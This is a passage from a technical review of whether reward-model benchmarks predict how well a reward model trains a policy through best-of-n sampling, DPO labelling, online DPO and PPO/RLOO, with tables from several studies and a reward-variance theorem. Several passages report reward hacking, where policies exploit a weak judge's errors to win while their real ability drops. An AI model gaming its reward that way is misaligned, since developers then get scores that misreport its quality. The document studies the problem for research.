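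Length may be part of the reason. Duan and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench questions in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. It was 0.49 for the ordinary reward model and 0.12 for the new one. If the same correlations held among one policy's answers to a prompt, and scores and lengths followed normal distributions, the ordinary reward model would select answers about 0.9 standard deviations longer than average at n = 16 and 1.4 at n = 400. The new one would select answers about 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations longer. The bias is the same at every n, but a larger sample contains more very long answers that could be selected.

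In this case, RewardBench scores would have identified the better reward model. With 40,000 training examples, the new kind scored 72.5 against 64.5 for the ordinary one when both were built on the same small Gemma model, and 79.7 against 75.7 with a newer Gemma. But a developer can't tell from these scores at what n the ordinary model starts to fail. A developer who plans to choose from 400 answers needs to test with 400, because a test with four will rarely include the unusual answers that cause the failure.

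## Labelling preference pairs for DPO

In DPO, the answer that best-of-n sampling would return becomes the chosen answer in a training pair. Training uses only which of the two answers scored higher, not the gap between their scores.

### What DPO needs from a labeller

The labeller's most important task is to pick a good answer as the chosen one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that DPO results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on the quality of the rejected ones. Pairs with a stronger contrast also work better, but largely because their chosen answers are better.

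Pairing the top-scored answer with another answer makes the pair easier to order correctly than a benchmark's accuracy suggests. Suppose a reward model with normally distributed noise correctly orders 70% of random pairs of the policy's answers. If it scores 16 answers and the developer pairs the top one with a random one of the other 15, about 80% of those pairs will be in the right order, because the top answer is usually well above average.

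The remaining mislabelled pairs can have more influence as training goes on. Let z be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which is positive once the policy has moved toward the chosen answer. Each pair pushes the policy with a strength proportional to σ(−z). All pairs start at z = 0 and push equally. Later, a pair that fits what the policy has learned might have z = 2 and σ(−z) = 0.12, while a mislabelled pair that contradicts it might have z = −2 and σ(−z) = 0.88. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but if the labeller keeps making the same mistake, such as preferring padded answers, the policy will probably learn it.

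The size of the scores matters if the developer uses it to decide which answers to pair. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared 21 ways of building pairs from the spread of scores on each prompt, and found that the rejected answer should score about two standard deviations below the average. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 16 answers is about 1.8 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of 200 is about 2.7 below. A developer who samples many answers and always rejects the lowest-scoring one therefore picks an answer that scores too low.

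### Nine labellers for one policy

Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether benchmarks predict a reward model's value as a DPO labeller. As described earlier, they used nine reward models to label the same 128,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained one policy on each resulting set of 8,000 preference pairs. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, supplied 7,000 of the prompts. The other 1,000 were questions from MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and MATH.

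They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, together with three untouched Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes. Users voted before learning which models they were comparing. The table shows the policies' Arena scores next to two results for each reward model on Frick and colleagues' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One is its accuracy on individual human votes. The other is the Spearman correlation between its ranking of 20 well-known language models and the users' ranking of them.

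| Reward model used as labeller | Accuracy on human votes | Match with ranking of 20 models | Arena score of the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (the starting policy) | | | 1178 |
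| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Labels from the best reward model raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score by 38 points, bringing it close to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's 1228. On the usual Arena scale, a 38-point gain means users would prefer the new policy to the old one about 55% of the time.

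Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the exact order is uncertain. The top four policies are clearly better than the starting policy. The bottom four are indistinguishable from it and from one another, and ArmoRM's policy is between the two groups.

Larger models did not reliably do better. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 31 points higher than the 20-billion-parameter version, well outside the margin of error.

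### Which benchmark scores predicted the votes

Among these reward models, Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Arena scores. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists RewardBench scores for four of the nine: 94.3 for the larger Skywork model (apparently for a slightly later version), 92.0 for Nemotron, 90.4 for ArmoRM and 90.2 for InternLM2-20B. Of these four, only ArmoRM produced a policy that scored above the starting point.

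This doesn't show that a bad RewardBench score is a good sign. Frick and colleagues picked popular, high-scoring reward models because those are the hardest to tell apart. A benchmark could still separate these nine from much worse ones. The overlap between Skywork's training data and RewardBench, described earlier, may also have raised the RewardBench scores of two of the weaker labellers.

Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations as a whole, but with only nine reward models, the confidence interval is wide. The accuracies in the table give a correlation of 0.71, and accuracy on coding prompts alone gives 0.79. Tests with checkable answers also predicted the votes, but less well on average. The correlation is 0.60 for mean accuracy over five such tests and 0.75 for MATH alone.

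None of the nine is very accurate on human votes. Three do worse than always choosing the longer answer, which would get 59.8% right.

By contrast, how well a reward model ranked the 20 language models did not predict the Arena scores (the correlation was −0.05). The larger Skywork model matched the users' ranking most closely but had the lowest accuracy on single votes, and its policy didn't improve. OffsetBias matched the users' ranking least closely, yet it produced one of the four good policies.

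LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests that accuracy is the better metric for ranking single answers, as in training, and rank correlation for comparing whole models. Each of the 20 models appears in about 1,600 of the benchmark's votes, so a reward model can make many mistakes on single answers and still get the averages right. Averaging is probably only part of the explanation, because random mistakes also partly cancel out over 8,000 DPO pairs. A reward model might also rank models well by recognising the style of the stronger ones, which wouldn't help it choose among 16 answers from one policy.

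A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories was more informative than its average accuracy. Frick and colleagues measured each reward model's accuracy in six categories of prompt, rescaled the categories so that all counted equally, and scored the model by a value near its lowest result. This raised the correlation to 0.80. It may help because an average can hide a weak category. Nemotron, for example, tied for third among the nine reward models on instruction-following prompts but came eighth on coding.

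The policy wrote all the answers before training began, so it had no chance to search for weaknesses in the reward model. Frick and colleagues' suggestion that the policy can exploit any such weakness during training therefore fits online reinforcement learning better. A simpler explanation here is that a reward model bad at judging code mislabels the coding pairs, which makes the policy worse at code. The gain from 0.77 to 0.80 is also far too small to establish with nine reward models.

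The PPE results don't support another possible explanation for RewardBench's failure, which is that its answers come from models other than the trained policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns about this problem. PPE measured how well each reward model separates right from wrong answers (its ROC AUC) on answers from four models. The correlation between ROC AUC and the Arena scores was lowest (0.41) on answers from Llama-3-8B, the model most closely related to the trained policy, and highest (0.67) on answers from Claude 3 Haiku.

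### Reasons for caution

Four of the people who built PPE (Evan Frick, Tianle Li, Jiantao Jiao and Banghua Zhu) also helped build Athene, whose two reward models came first and second. The votes were blind, so this can't have influenced the users directly. But without the two Athene models, the correlation between accuracy on human votes and Arena score falls from 0.71 to 0.28, and the correlation for MATH falls from 0.75 to 0.58. PPE identified two very good labellers, but it's much less clear that accuracy on its human votes could rank the other seven.

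The comparison also favoured PPE over RewardBench, because PPE's human votes, most of the DPO prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues made sure that the MMLU-Pro and MATH questions used in training weren't in the benchmark, but they don't mention doing the same for the 7,000 Arena prompts. PPE scores will probably match policy quality less closely for a developer who trains on other prompts or for users with other tastes.

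Arena users might have rewarded longer or more heavily formatted answers, so Frick and colleagues also calculated scores that adjust for length and formatting. The ranking of the policies barely changed, and the best policy still scored 32 points higher than the starting one. Correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while correlations with the checkable tests stayed the same.

They also compared seven metrics in seven categories using only the human votes. The best of these 49 correlations would probably be weaker in a new experiment.

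Finally, they tested one starting policy and one offline algorithm, and they note that online algorithms may need different qualities in a reward model. Metrics for overoptimization, such as the end score of a best-of-k curve, predicted little here but might matter more in a method that keeps generating new answers.

### Later tests with other labellers

Two later experiments also found that the labeller with the higher RewardBench score can be the worse choice. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, compared labels from the larger Skywork reward model, which scored 94.3 on RewardBench, with labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge, which scored 84.0. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with DPO on each set of labels. The policy trained on the judge's labels did better on all six evaluations, by 1.4 points on average.

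He and colleagues take this as a sign that RewardBench undervalues judges. The comparison covers only two labellers, so the cause could be either the benchmark or something particular to these two. Several of the evaluations also grade the policies with a language-model judge, which may favour a policy trained on another judge's labels.

The wording of the judge's prompt mattered more than the choice between these two labellers. With the same judge, policies trained on labels from six different prompts had average scores between 40.3 and 43.5. The best prompt was the simplest, which asked the judge to score one answer at a time. The worst asked it to compare two answers using detailed guidelines and explain its decision. A RewardBench score for the underlying language model can't measure this difference. He et al. also cite work on Tulu 3 that found little difference between policies trained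 on labels from different language-model judges.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested more labellers. It sampled two answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of a set of prompts from real conversations, then trained the same model on the labelled pairs. One labeller was a 72-billion-parameter judge that scored each answer as a whole. Another was the same judge scoring each answer separately on every item in a checklist of yes-or-no questions for that prompt, such as whether the text is in Spanish. Small programs helped score the items that code could check.

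| Labeller | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the starting policy) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without checklists | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

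The first three columns measure how well the policy follows detailed instructions, and the last two cover general chat. IFEval is the strict prompt-level score, FollowBench is the share of prompts where the policy met every constraint, and AlpacaEval is the length-adjusted score. Only the checklist labels improved scores on every evaluation, though the gain on this version of IFEval is negligible.

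On RewardBench, the checklist scores are lower than ArmoRM's on Chat (90.0 vs. 96.9), Safety (71.4 vs. 90.5) and Reasoning (88.5 vs. 97.3), and higher only on Chat Hard. A developer who chose by RewardBench would have picked Skywork, which was the best labeller for chat but made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench. The ranking of the labellers depends on what the developer wants to improve. None of the five evaluations tests safety, so they could not show whether the checklists' biggest weakness on RewardBench affects the policy.

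The paper also gives examples of how labellers go wrong. The judge without checklists gave 100 out of 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to an answer full of fragments in several languages, so DPO could not learn from its scores which answer was better. Skywork scored two similarly good sentences containing the word "dense" at 33.1 and 8.0. For each reward model, the experiment kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score differences, so a gap like that could have put an arbitrary preference into the training data.

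The advice for judges is inconsistent across these experiments. Detailed guidelines hurt in *AIR*, but checklists helped in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Averaging five scores per answer also produced worse policies in *AIR*, while the checklist paper averages 25 and reports less consistent gains on FollowBench with fewer. The checklist method scores each requirement separately, which may make detailed criteria easier for a judge to apply.

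### When the benchmark matches the task

Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on their benchmark, Libra Bench, did predict DPO results. The benchmark contains 3,740 solutions to difficult math problems, and the evaluator has to classify each as correct or incorrect. They used seven reward models and judges to label solutions from two small reasoning models, paired solutions labelled correct with solutions labelled incorrect, and trained both models on the pairs with DPO. For both, higher accuracy on Libra Bench correlated with better results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard math exam.

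The best labeller was the paper's own Libra-RM-32B-MATH. DPO on its labels, which it made without access to the correct answers, raised one policy's AIME 2025 score from 39.2% to 43.3% and the other's from 30.7% to 35.4%. The model scores 89.1 on RewardBench, below the larger Skywork model's 94.3, but it scores 81.7% on Libra Bench, where Skywork gets 55.1%, barely above chance.

Even this labeller makes many imperfect pairs. On Libra Bench, where half of the solutions are correct, the model is right about 78% of the solutions it labels correct and 87% of those it labels incorrect. If those errors are independent, about 68% of its pairs would contain a correct chosen solution and an incorrect rejected one, and only 3% would be reversed. In the rest, both solutions would be correct or both incorrect, which wastes training but is less harmful than a reversed pair.

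Libra Bench is unusually close to the outcome it predicts. It includes problems from the same two AIME exams that Zhou and colleagues used to grade the policies, and some of its solutions come from one of the two policies. The seven labellers also vary widely in accuracy, which makes a correlation easier to find than among nine similar leaderboard models. The result supports testing a labeller on the kind of problem the policy must solve, but it doesn't show that Libra Bench would predict results on new problems equally well.

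### Labelling fresh answers during training

In online DPO, the developer repeats the labelling as the policy changes. At each step, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model or judge labels pairs of them, and the developer updates the policy on those pairs. The reward model or judge therefore has to work well on answers that earlier labels helped to shape.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) studied several methods related to DPO, with Nemotron-4-340B as the gold reward. After three rounds of online training, a 70-billion-parameter policy reached a win rate of 93.8%. Online training generally beat offline training in each round, but the gap shrank over time. When a reward model trained on the preference data replaced Nemotron as the labeller, online training barely improved on the starting policy. So a labeller that only approximates the gold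 reward can lose almost all of the benefit of online training. Nemotron's own scores defined quality in this experiment, so its success as a labeller is compatible with its last place on Chatbot Arena.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, varied the judge in online DPO on policies with up to 7 billion parameters. They mainly tested whether choosing informative pairs works better than choosing pairs at random, and found that it mostly didn't. They also measured how often each judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's, and how the policy's accuracy changed on seven standard tests.

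With a deliberately weak judge built on DeBERTa, a small older language model, the win rate often passed 90%, while average accuracy on the standard tests could fall by more than 10 points. The same judge labelled the pairs and decided the wins, so the policy could score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which ranks sixth on RewardBench 2, the win rate for a small Qwen policy was only 50–60%, and the harmlessness runs showed a more conservative trade-off between wins and general ability. These results agree with the benchmark when a weak judge is compared with a highly ranked one, but Oh and colleagues didn't test whether benchmark scores could rank several good judges.

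The policy being trained also affected the results. When Gemma-2B was trained on random pairs labelled by Beaver-7B, a reward model built for safety, its accuracy on the standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs. Some runs collapsed while others with the same labeller did not. A developer who compares two labellers with one training run each could easily mistake such a collapse for a difference between the labellers.

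## Supplying the reward in online reinforcement learning

As in online DPO, the policy's answers keep changing during online reinforcement learning, so a reward model that does well on prepared answers may do badly on later ones. Malik and colleagues tested how well benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained policy by running PPO with 17 reward models they had trained.

### Seventeen reward models, one policy

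Malik and colleagues started training from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy they had used in their best-of-16 experiment. The training prompts came from Tulu 3's preference data, a set of 270,000 answer pairs that GPT-4o had labelled. They scored each trained policy by its average on nine standard tasks and reported the best checkpoint. The starting policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
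| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu data, some with Skywork data added | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the three spoiled reward models, the worst of which lowered the policy's score to 16 points below its starting point. It was no help in choosing among the nine reward models in the first row. Their RewardBench 2 scores differ by almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points, and the best policy came from the second-lowest scorer.

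Choosing the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score would have worked badly. That model scored 72.6 on the benchmark and produced a policy that scored 54.5, barely above its starting score. Another reward model scored only 55.5 on the benchmark but produced a policy that scored 60.7. Even one of the spoiled models, with a benchmark score of 41.4, did at least as well in PPO as all three reward models built on Llama.

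Other benchmarks would also have misled the developer. The same top model beats the 55.5 model by 88.9 to 76.2 on the original RewardBench and by 70.1 to 65.9 on RM-Bench. It also leads on both parts of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, though its lead on the human-vote part is only 63.2 to 62.5.

The differences within the first row may be mostly noise, because policies can differ by around a point even when their reward models share the same listed settings. Two reward models in that row have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. Two of the Llama-based models also share all their listed settings, and their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8.

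Something other than the reward model may also have limited the scores. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which Ai2 trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model, scores 60.3, about the same as the nine PPO policies. If this policy can't get much above 60 with these data and prompts, a better reward model would make little difference to the score. Reporting the best checkpoint narrows the differences further, because a reward model that raises the policy's score to 60 and then lowers it gets the same result as one that keeps it there. A developer who can't evaluate many checkpoints might see larger differences between reward models.

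### Lineage and training prompts

Malik and colleagues blame the results in the last two rows on a mismatch between the reward model and the training setup. In the last row, the mismatch is in lineage, the family of base and post-trained checkpoints that a model comes from. Ai2 trained Tulu 3 8B first on example answers (SFT), then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning. Two of the nine successful reward models started from the final stage instead of the SFT stage, and they worked about as well as the others.

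Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their post-training. Malik and colleagues didn't try less closely related models, such as Qwen, in PPO, because it is complicated to implement when the reward model and policy use different tokenizers. If the difference in lineage caused the poor results, sharing a base model was not enough to prevent them.

The cleanest comparison is between three reward models trained with the same data, learning rate and number of epochs. The one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.0 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it scored 60.4. The two built on Llama scored about 72 on the benchmark, but their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8. Malik and colleagues also ran PPO for the Llama-based models with a weaker KL penalty, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained.

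As further evidence, Malik and colleagues found on 977 prompts that reward models slightly favor answers from their own model family. This preference persisted when they compared only reward models with the same training data. Training on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, also made reward models rank Tulu's answers higher.

It isn't obvious how this preference would harm PPO, where one policy writes all the answers. If a Llama-based reward model took one point off every Tulu answer, the advantages would stay the same, because PPO subtracts the expected reward. The preference would matter if some of the policy's answers looked more like Llama's than others. The reward model might then push the policy toward Llama's style instead of toward better answers. A Tulu-based reward model might favour answers typical of the starting policy, which would act much like an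 extra KL penalty. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

It also doesn't separate lineage from other properties of the three Llama-based reward models. Their scores might have had a different scale, which changes the effective strength of the KL penalty, or might have varied too little across the policy's answers. A good test would be to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both kinds of reward model. If lineage explains the result, the Llama-based ones should produce the better policy.

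The evidence for matching prompts is weaker. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data differ from the successful ones in their training prompts, but also in the answers they were trained on, who labelled those answers and the amount of data (80,000 pairs instead of 270,000). They did poorly in best-of-16, so they may be worse at judging these tasks. Poor judging can't explain why the three Llama-based models were unsuccessful, because they took the top three places in best-of-16. All three had trained on Tulu's preference data, so matching prompts weren't enough to make them succeed.

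### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than its checkpoint. Developers would train a new reward model with the same data and settings, but start from their own policy or an earlier stage of it. In the comparison above, this would have lowered the reward model's benchmark score by about 4 points and raised the policy's score by about 5.

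Developers can follow this advice only if the recipe is public, and Skywork hasn't released the training data for the leader on RewardBench 2. The results also give little reason to search for the best recipe. The reward model trained for three epochs at a high learning rate had the lowest benchmark score of the nine, 49.8, but the policy trained with it still reached 60.2. A developer who starts from the right checkpoint and avoids badly wrong labels may already have most of the benefit.

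### An earlier plateau

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found that better reward models brought little improvement. Their policy was Tulu 2 13B, an older model built on Llama 2 that averaged 56.8 over 11 evaluations before preference training. They built reward models of two sizes from Tulu 2. Some were trained only on UltraFeedback, a set of machine-labelled preferences, and others on a mix of UltraFeedback and five other datasets. All the PPO prompts in this comparison came from UltraFeedback.

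| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average, though the averages differ by only 1.2 points, the same range as among Malik and colleagues' nine. All four reward models shared the policy's lineage and had been trained on the source of the prompts, so they correspond to the first row of the earlier table. Both experiments found a plateau within that group.

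The reward models differed more on individual tasks than on average. The 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the policy's GSM8K math score from 46.0 to 58.0, at least 5 points more than any other reward model did. The 70B reward model trained on mixed data produced the best AlpacaEval 2 score, by almost 5 points. A developer could not have determined from RewardBench or best-of-16 scores which one to use for math and which for chat. With longer training, AlpacaEval scores continued to rise while GSM8K and IFEval scores fell.

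The choice of reward model can still matter despite the plateau. Ivison and colleagues also ran PPO with 13B reward models trained on five different datasets, and the policies' averages ranged from 55.9 to 62.2. The policy trained with the Chatbot Arena reward model had the lowest average, and its safety score fell from 91.8 to 79.4. Each run took its prompts from the same dataset as its reward model, so differences in the prompts may account for some of the range.

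Ivison and colleagues tested the role of prompts more directly by changing the PPO prompts while keeping the same reward models. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, both 70B reward models brought large gains in math, and the best policy reached 62%. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. They suggest that it generalized poorly to prompts unlike those in its training data.

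Unfamiliar prompts also hurt some policies much more than others. Adding math and code prompts to the mix lowered the Tulu 2 policies' averages by 0.3 to 0.7 points. With a newer 8B policy built on Llama 3 and a 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the same kind of change lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9, below the policy's starting average of 61.3. Its reasoning score fell by 20 points. Developers should therefore test a reward model on prompts from a new subject before using it for training on that subject.

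### Reward models from other families

The lineage effect can't be a strict rule. Ma and colleagues, who built the benchmark of personal preferences, also used their six reward models for PPO. They used the same small Qwen policy and grading as in their best-of-16 test, and none of the six reward models came from the Qwen family. Before training, the policy averaged 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1.

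| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |

Two of the three InternLM2 reward models more than doubled the Qwen policy's score, and the third nearly halved it. A reward model can therefore greatly improve a policy from an unrelated family, but family alone doesn't determine the result. A Qwen-based reward model might have done even better.

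Benchmark accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with the PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for the two older sets of personalized preferences. However, a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The reward model with the best PPO results also had the highest benchmark accuracy, but the one with the second-best PPO results had the lowest, at 54.4%, not far above chance.

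These PPO runs had no KL penalty, and they look unstable. The policy trained with the 8B Skywork model scored 0.36 on questions about lifestyle but only 0.02 on questions about society. A KL penalty or a different random seed might have changed the order.

### Why best-of-n is a poor stand-in

Best-of-n takes much less compute than PPO, so it can be used to test reward models before PPO training. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, this would have worked quite well for choosing a reward model. Best-of-16 ranked the six reward models in the same order as PPO, except that two neighbours swapped places. However, all six improved on the starting policy in best-of-16, while two made it worse in PPO, so best-of-16 would not have revealed which ones were harmful.

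Even the ranking of Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models differed between selecting answers and training policies. The three built on Llama were the best at selecting answers but among the worst for training. The reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 averaged only 48.0 in best-of-16, below one of the reward models trained on flipped labels, but it produced one of the better policies.

Results in best-of-n and PPO can also diverge for reasons other than lineage. In Fang and colleagues' experiments with soft and hard labels, three reward models performed similarly in best-of-n, but only the ordinary soft-label model still performed well in PPO. All three started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and were trained on the same preference pairs, and the policy was the 1B model from the same series. Both tests used the same 500 prompts and the same gold reward model.

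Fang and colleagues attribute the decline with the other two reward models to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model. Best-of-n stays closer to the original policy, so those errors are less likely to affect it. The soft-label model's smaller margins may also have helped it in PPO by giving the KL penalty more weight, unless the code rescaled the rewards. Best-of-n would not reveal this difference. *R-Align* similarly reports that two judges had nearly equal benchmark scores, but only one caused the policy to collapse.

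### More policies and another algorithm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested whether reward model accuracy predicts training results for several policies. They used 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores to train four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They repeated each combination three times. ArmoRM, which was not among the 13, supplied the gold reward. They trained with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt. GRPO gave similar results.

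Shang and colleagues found that the Spearman correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though they measured both with the same gold reward and tested accuracy on examples from the training set. The correlation can therefore be poor even when a benchmark has the right prompts and the same standard of quality. They saw similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, used another gold reward model, or had a GPT judge compare the policies' answers.

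With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the result for any one policy is uncertain. But the weak relationship recurs across three families of policy. It also doesn't depend on PPO's value model, which RLOO and GRPO lack. None of the policies in these experiments had more than 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the relationship is also weak for larger ones.

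Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy predicts so little because some errors do no harm and others even help. They analyse a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers, each with its own adjustable weight. The weight of an answer changes at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and each of 69 bad ones 1%. Their gold rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.44. The excellent answer gets a push of 0.01 × 1.44 (its probability times its advantage over the average), or about 0.014. The mediocre one gets 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, which is 26 times as much. The mediocre answer quickly comes to dominate, and at first the excellent one becomes even rarer. Once nearly every answer is mediocre, the excellent one has an advantage of only 0.2 and almost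 never appears, so the policy nearly stops improving.

If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the average drops to −0.98 and only the excellent answer scores above it, so the policy moves straight toward that answer. This reward model is less accurate than a perfect one because it scores the mediocre answer the same as the bad ones, but it trains the policy faster. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

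The reverse error, giving a middling reward to a common bad answer, is harmful because the policy can get stuck on that answer even though the best answer scores higher. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes makes little difference, at least for a limited amount of training. Because policies write different answers, the same reward model can help one and hold back another. This is a reason to test a reward model with the policy it will train, but it doesn't mean that a shared lineage between the two will always help.

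They saw a similar effect with GRPO when a program supplied the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints and gave half a point for each one the answer met. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that one, and rewarding only answers that met both could then work better. But in other cases with one much easier constraint, the policy learned both from the half points, while the all-or-nothing reward failed.

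Shang and colleagues used the theory to build a more lenient accuracy test. The reward model loses a point only if a wrong answer scores at least as high as both the right answer and the average of the policy's answers. Training wouldn't push the policy toward a wrong answer that scores below that average, so scoring it above the right one is probably harmless. The tester has to sample answers from the policy to estimate the average, but this takes little compute compared with a training run. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy and led to better choices of reward model. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help. None of these measures reached a correlation of 0.4, so a developer could use them to narrow a list of candidates but would still need trial runs to choose among the rest.

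## Why online reinforcement learning needs scores that spread

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but online reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. If a policy's answers to a prompt all get nearly the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the order is perfect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), proves this formally and tests it by training policies.

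The key quantity is reward variance. To calculate it for a prompt, a developer samples many answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and averages the squared distances between the scores and their mean. The result depends on both the policy and the reward model, so no benchmark with a fixed set of answers can measure it.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. The gold rewards for these answers are 1, 0 and −1, so its average gold reward is −0.3. A "narrow" reward model ranks all three correctly, but with gaps of only 0.01 between scores. A "wide" one has large gaps but wrongly scores C above B.

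For the simplified policy described earlier, in which each answer has its own adjustable weight, the first step with a learning rate of 1 looks like this:

| | Narrow | Wide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of A, B and C | 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00006 | 0.49 |
| Changes in the weights | +0.0026, +0.0009, −0.0035 | +0.22, −0.27, +0.05 |
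| New probabilities | 20.1%, 30.1%, 49.9% | 24.8%, 22.8%, 52.4% |
| Gain in average gold reward | 0.002 | 0.025 |

The wide model's mistake makes the worst answer more common at first. But the gold reward rises 12 times as much as with the narrow model, because A becomes more likely much faster. Both reward models would lead the policy to A with enough steps, but the wide model, though less accurate, would produce the better policy on a limited training budget.

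### The theorem

Razin and colleagues prove that a low reward variance always makes training slow. They assume that scores lie between −1 and 1, that the policy computes its word probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by γ is then at least

min(1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β))) / (8L²J²) × 1/V^(1/3)

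Here V is the starting policy's reward variance averaged over the training prompts, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and L is the maximum answer length in tokens. J is the largest value, up to that time, of a measure of how strongly the policy's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The limit applies to both the gold reward and the reward model's own score.

The first step of the proof, which earlier work had already shown, is that low variance makes the gradient small. The gradient could still grow quickly once training began, so Razin and colleagues also show that it changes slowly.

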